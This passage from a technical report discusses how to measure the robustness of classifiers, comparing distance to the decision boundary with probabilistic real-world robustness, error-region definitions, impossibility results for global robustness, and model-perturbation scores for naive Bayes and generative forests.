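Their analysis shows two ways in which inputs at the same distance from the boundary can differ in their risk of a changed prediction. The first involves the shape of the boundary. Suppose a rule approves an applicant only if two scores both exceed their thresholds, and each score has an independent, normally distributed measurement error with standard deviation 1. An applicant who is 1 above the first threshold and 10 above the second keeps the approval 84% of the time. An applicant who is 1 above both thresholds keeps it only 71% of the time, although both applicants are at distance 1 from the boundary.

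The smallest perturbation also leaves out the direction of the errors, which matters for linear classifiers too. If an input is 1 away from a flat boundary and the errors perpendicular to the boundary have a standard deviation of 0.2, the prediction almost never changes. If the larger errors are in that direction instead, with a standard deviation of 1, the prediction changes 16% of the time.

For categorical features, Scher and Trügler suggest using a table of the probabilities that one value turns into another. If clerks record "nurse" as "carer" in 2% of cases, the calculation uses that figure directly, and nobody has to decide how far apart the two occupations are.

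One study compared real-world robustness with estimated distance to the decision boundary on two small public datasets, one of flower measurements and one of radar signals, drawing 10,000 perturbed versions of each input. The two measures ranked some inputs differently. For inputs far from the boundary, extra distance made almost no difference to the probability that the prediction would change. On the flower data, the estimated robustness also depended on how errors in different features were assumed to be correlated.

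In Scher and Trügler's most realistic test, a classifier used ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria would be below 10 kilometres. They estimated the uncertainty in each input from ten alternative reconstructions of each hour's weather. Most predictions had a real-world robustness close to 1, and none was below 0.5, so no prediction was more likely than not to change. This can't be determined from the distances alone. The uncertainty estimates are rough because ten reconstructions can describe at most nine independent directions of error among ten variables. DeepFool computed the distances, so its search error may explain some of the disagreement between the two measures.

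The error in a flip probability estimated by sampling depends on the number of samples and not on the number of features, as Han and colleagues point out. Scher and Trügler are therefore too pessimistic about estimating this probability when they expect sampling to fail with many features. It is harder to describe realistic errors in thousands of features. Sampling can also miss rare failures, however many features there are. If 10,000 samples produce no flip, we can be 95% confident only that the flip probability is below about 0.03%.

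An advantage of the worst-case distance is that it needs no model of the errors. If no measurement error can exceed 0.5 and the true distance is 0.6, no error can change the prediction, however the errors are distributed. But a good distance doesn't guarantee robustness to larger natural changes. Scher and Trügler cite Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), who found that image networks robust to adversarial examples aren't necessarily robust to naturally occurring perturbations.

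### When the right answer changes too

So far, a changed prediction has counted as a failure. It is a failure only if the right answer stayed the same. The definition that Diochnos and colleagues prefer, which they call "error region", allows for this by comparing the perturbed input's prediction with its own true label. Their names for the changed-answer and wrong-answer distances are "prediction change" and "corrupted instance". Two extreme classifiers show how far the three can diverge:

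| Definition | A classifier that is always right | A classifier that always answers "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | Distance to the nearest input of another class | Infinite |
| Corrupted instance | Distance to the nearest input of another class | Infinite for cats, 0 for everything else |
| Error region | Infinite | Distance to the nearest non-cat for cats, 0 for everything else |

Only the error-region definition gives the perfect classifier a perfect score.

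Diochnos and colleagues used the error-region definition to prove a limit on the robustness of every classifier whose inputs are strings of n random bits. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of the strings and n is large, the average number of bits that must be changed to reach a string it gets wrong is at most 1.17√n.

The number comes from placing the errors as far as possible from all other strings. Suppose the classifier is wrong on exactly the 1% of strings with the fewest ones. The number of ones averages n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2, and the lowest 1% starts 2.33 standard deviations below the average. A typical string therefore has to lose about 1.16√n ones to become an error. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how fast a set grows when we add its neighbours, shows that no other arrangement puts the same share of errors farther away.

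For 10,000 bits and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 116 changes, or just over 1% of the string. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises the limit only to about 240.

The theorem doesn't transfer directly to photographs, because it concerns uniformly random bits, which look like static, while real images occupy a tiny, structured part of the space. It also limits only the distance to a mistake, not to a change of prediction.

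The main argument for measuring robustness by the distance to a changed prediction is still that it needs no labels for perturbed inputs, because the perturbations are assumed to be too small to change the true class.

### A large distance can be a fault

The assumption fails for larger perturbations. Suppose someone closes the open top of a handwritten 4 by turning eight black pixels white, and every reader now sees a 9. The ℓ2 size of the change is √8, or about 2.8. A classifier whose prediction is constant within an ℓ2 distance of 3 of the original image still predicts 4, so it makes a mistake because the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction is too large.

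Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that real defences can raise a network's robustness score partly by making it ignore changes that matter. They altered images by less than the amount that certain networks could provably withstand. People assigned some of the altered images to a new class, while the networks kept their original answers. They also found that defences against the usual attacks made networks worse on these images.

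The four norms also measure visible change badly. If a vertical stroke 20 pixels high and one pixel wide moves one column to the right, a reader would hardly notice, but 40 pixels switch between black and white.

| Change | Pixels changed (ℓ0) | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Does the digit change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the top of the 4 | 8 | 8 | 2.8 | 1 | yes |
| Moving a stroke by one column | 40 | 40 | 6.3 | 1 | no |

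No threshold in any of these norms would allow the harmless change and exclude the harmful one.

Despite these examples, a small distance is still evidence of a weakness. If an imperceptible perturbation changes the classifier's output from 4 to 9, the classifier is wrong, whatever happens at a distance of 3. The problem is that the mean distance and the Defense Optimality Index treat more distance as better without limit. Capping the distance at the perturbation size where true labels start to change avoids most of this problem, although that size varies from image to image.

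### Text, tables and less restricted attackers

The norms fit text even worse than they fit images. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" reverses the meaning, while replacing three other words with synonyms preserves it. The smallest perturbation measured in words will often be an edit that should change the prediction.

In tabular data, distances depend on the choice of units, and a norm can also place impossible records close to real ones. Lowering a 45-year-old's age to 20 may be a small change after scaling, but the new record is impossible if it still shows 25 years in the same job. Numbering occupations from 1 to 12 distorts distances too, because it puts occupation 1 closer to 2 than to 12 even though the order is arbitrary.

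These objections apply to particular norms, and the smallest perturbation is well defined under any other measure of a change's size. Lowd and Meek already gave each word a different weight when measuring a spammer's changes, and a search can be restricted to records that could exist. But someone has to choose the weights and constraints, and the result depends on them, just as rankings of classifiers depend on the norm.

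Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected more broadly that many real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. Someone who wants to get a prohibited photo past a filter can crop it, add a border or choose another photo. If a filter misses 5% of prohibited photos, an attacker with 20 of them can expect one to get through without any perturbation. The size of the smallest perturbation has no bearing on this attack, and the error rate on ordinary inputs matters more.

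Small perturbations still matter for two reasons. First, some attackers must stay close to the original, such as a person who uploads a stolen film and wants viewers to enjoy it. Second, an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a small distance is evidence of weakness against both kinds of attacker. A large distance is evidence of strength only against attackers who must stay close to the original.

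### No classifier is robust at every point

All of these criticisms concern the distance of a given input. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Izza and Marques-Silva criticise claims about a whole model. They call a classifier globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same prediction, and observe that a classifier with continuous features can have this property, for any ε above zero, only if it gives every input the same class.

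We can prove this by moving from one input to another with a different prediction, in steps shorter than ε. The prediction must change during some step, and the two ends of that step violate the condition.

They illustrate this with a one-feature classifier trained on five points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class, and 0.7 and 1 in the other. The classifier gets all five right and switches class at about 0.6946. The point 0.7 is only 0.0054 from the boundary, although the nearest training point of the other class is 0.3 away.

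Izza and Marques-Silva also argue that experiments on samples of inputs can never show conclusively whether a model is robust, and that efforts to certify robustness can be ineffective. Their argument is a strong reason not to call a model "robust" or "certified" without qualification. A certificate for one input covers only the ball around that input, so a neighbouring input needs its own certificate.

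The argument is less damaging to the indices in this report, which support a weaker claim. A classifier with a robust accuracy of 60% can still have a decision boundary. Any useful classifier has one, so what matters is how many likely inputs lie close to it. Izza and Marques-Silva object to relying on likely inputs because the data can drift after deployment. They are right that drift makes a test set less reliable, but this also affects accuracy measured on that set.

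The theorem need not hold for a classifier that can decline to answer. If the classifier abstains on every input within ε of its boundary, any two inputs that it assigns to different classes are more than ε apart. The drawback is the share of inputs it leaves unanswered.

### Perturbing the model instead of the input

The smallest perturbation doesn't measure uncertainty about the classifier itself, which can come from drifting data or scarce training data. An input can be far from the boundary only because the training set had almost no examples nearby, and a slightly different training set would have put the boundary somewhere else.

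Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, therefore keep the input fixed and change the model. They work with generative classifiers, which learn the joint probability p(c, x) of every combination of a class c and features x, and predict the class with the highest joint probability. To perturb the model, they mix it with an arbitrary second distribution q:

new model = (1 − ε) · p + ε · q

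The robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε for which some choice of q changes it. The most damaging q puts all its probability on the strongest rival class together with the observed features. Solving for the point at which the two classes tie gives

ε = gap / (1 + gap)

where the gap is the joint probability of the predicted class minus that of the strongest rival. If these are 0.06 and 0.02, the gap is 0.04 and ε is about 0.038.

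This measure differs from confidence because it uses joint probabilities:

| Input | Predicted class | Strongest rival | Confidence with two classes | Smallest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common features | 0.06 | 0.04 | 60% | 0.020 |
| Rare features | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 99% | 0.001 |

The classifier is almost certain about the rare input, but a tiny error in the learned probabilities could reverse its prediction. A model trained on few examples is likely to contain such errors.

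Detavernier and De Bock tested the idea on naive Bayes classifiers, which assume that features are independent within each class. They generated artificial data with three classes and four features and used training sets of 25, 50 or 100 examples. In some runs, the training data came from a different distribution than the test data. They sorted 1,000 test predictions by robustness and checked whether the most robust ones were right more often, then did the same with five standard measures of uncertainty. With smaller training sets and larger differences between the distributions, the uncertainty measures became much worse at picking out correct predictions. The robustness measures got considerably worse only in the hardest setting. However, the artificial data mostly satisfied the independence assumption, which real data rarely do.

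The September 2026 follow-up, *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, had more mixed results on 11 benchmark datasets. It covers naive Bayes classifiers and generative forests, a version of random forests that learns joint probabilities, and perturbs their internal probabilities in three ways. The table shows the generative forests' average accuracy on the predictions that remained after Detavernier and De Bock used each type of score to discard the least trustworthy ones.

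| Predictions discarded | Three robustness scores | Three uncertainty scores from one model | Three uncertainty scores from retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.8% to 84.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% to 84.1% |
| 25% | 86.2% to 86.5% | 85.3% | 85.7% to 86.5% |
| 75% | 89.7% to 89.8% | 84.2% | 87.3% to 89.9% |
| 90% | 90.2% to 90.5% | 81.4% to 81.5% | 86.8% to 91.7% |

Discarding more predictions should raise accuracy, but with the single-model uncertainty scores, accuracy eventually fell, so the predictions these forests seemed most certain about were not the most reliable. The robustness scores didn't have this problem, and unlike the scores in the last column, they don't require retraining the classifier on resampled data. With naive Bayes the differences were smaller, and when 90% of predictions were discarded, accuracy was between 91.4% and 93.1% for every score. Detavernier and De Bock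 decline to name a best measure because the ranking changed with the model and the share of predictions discarded.

Neither study compared model perturbation with distances in the input space, so neither shows which better indicates reliability. The two measures apply to different risks. A prediction that survives large changes to the model may still flip when an attacker alters one feature, and only a measure based on changing the input can detect that.
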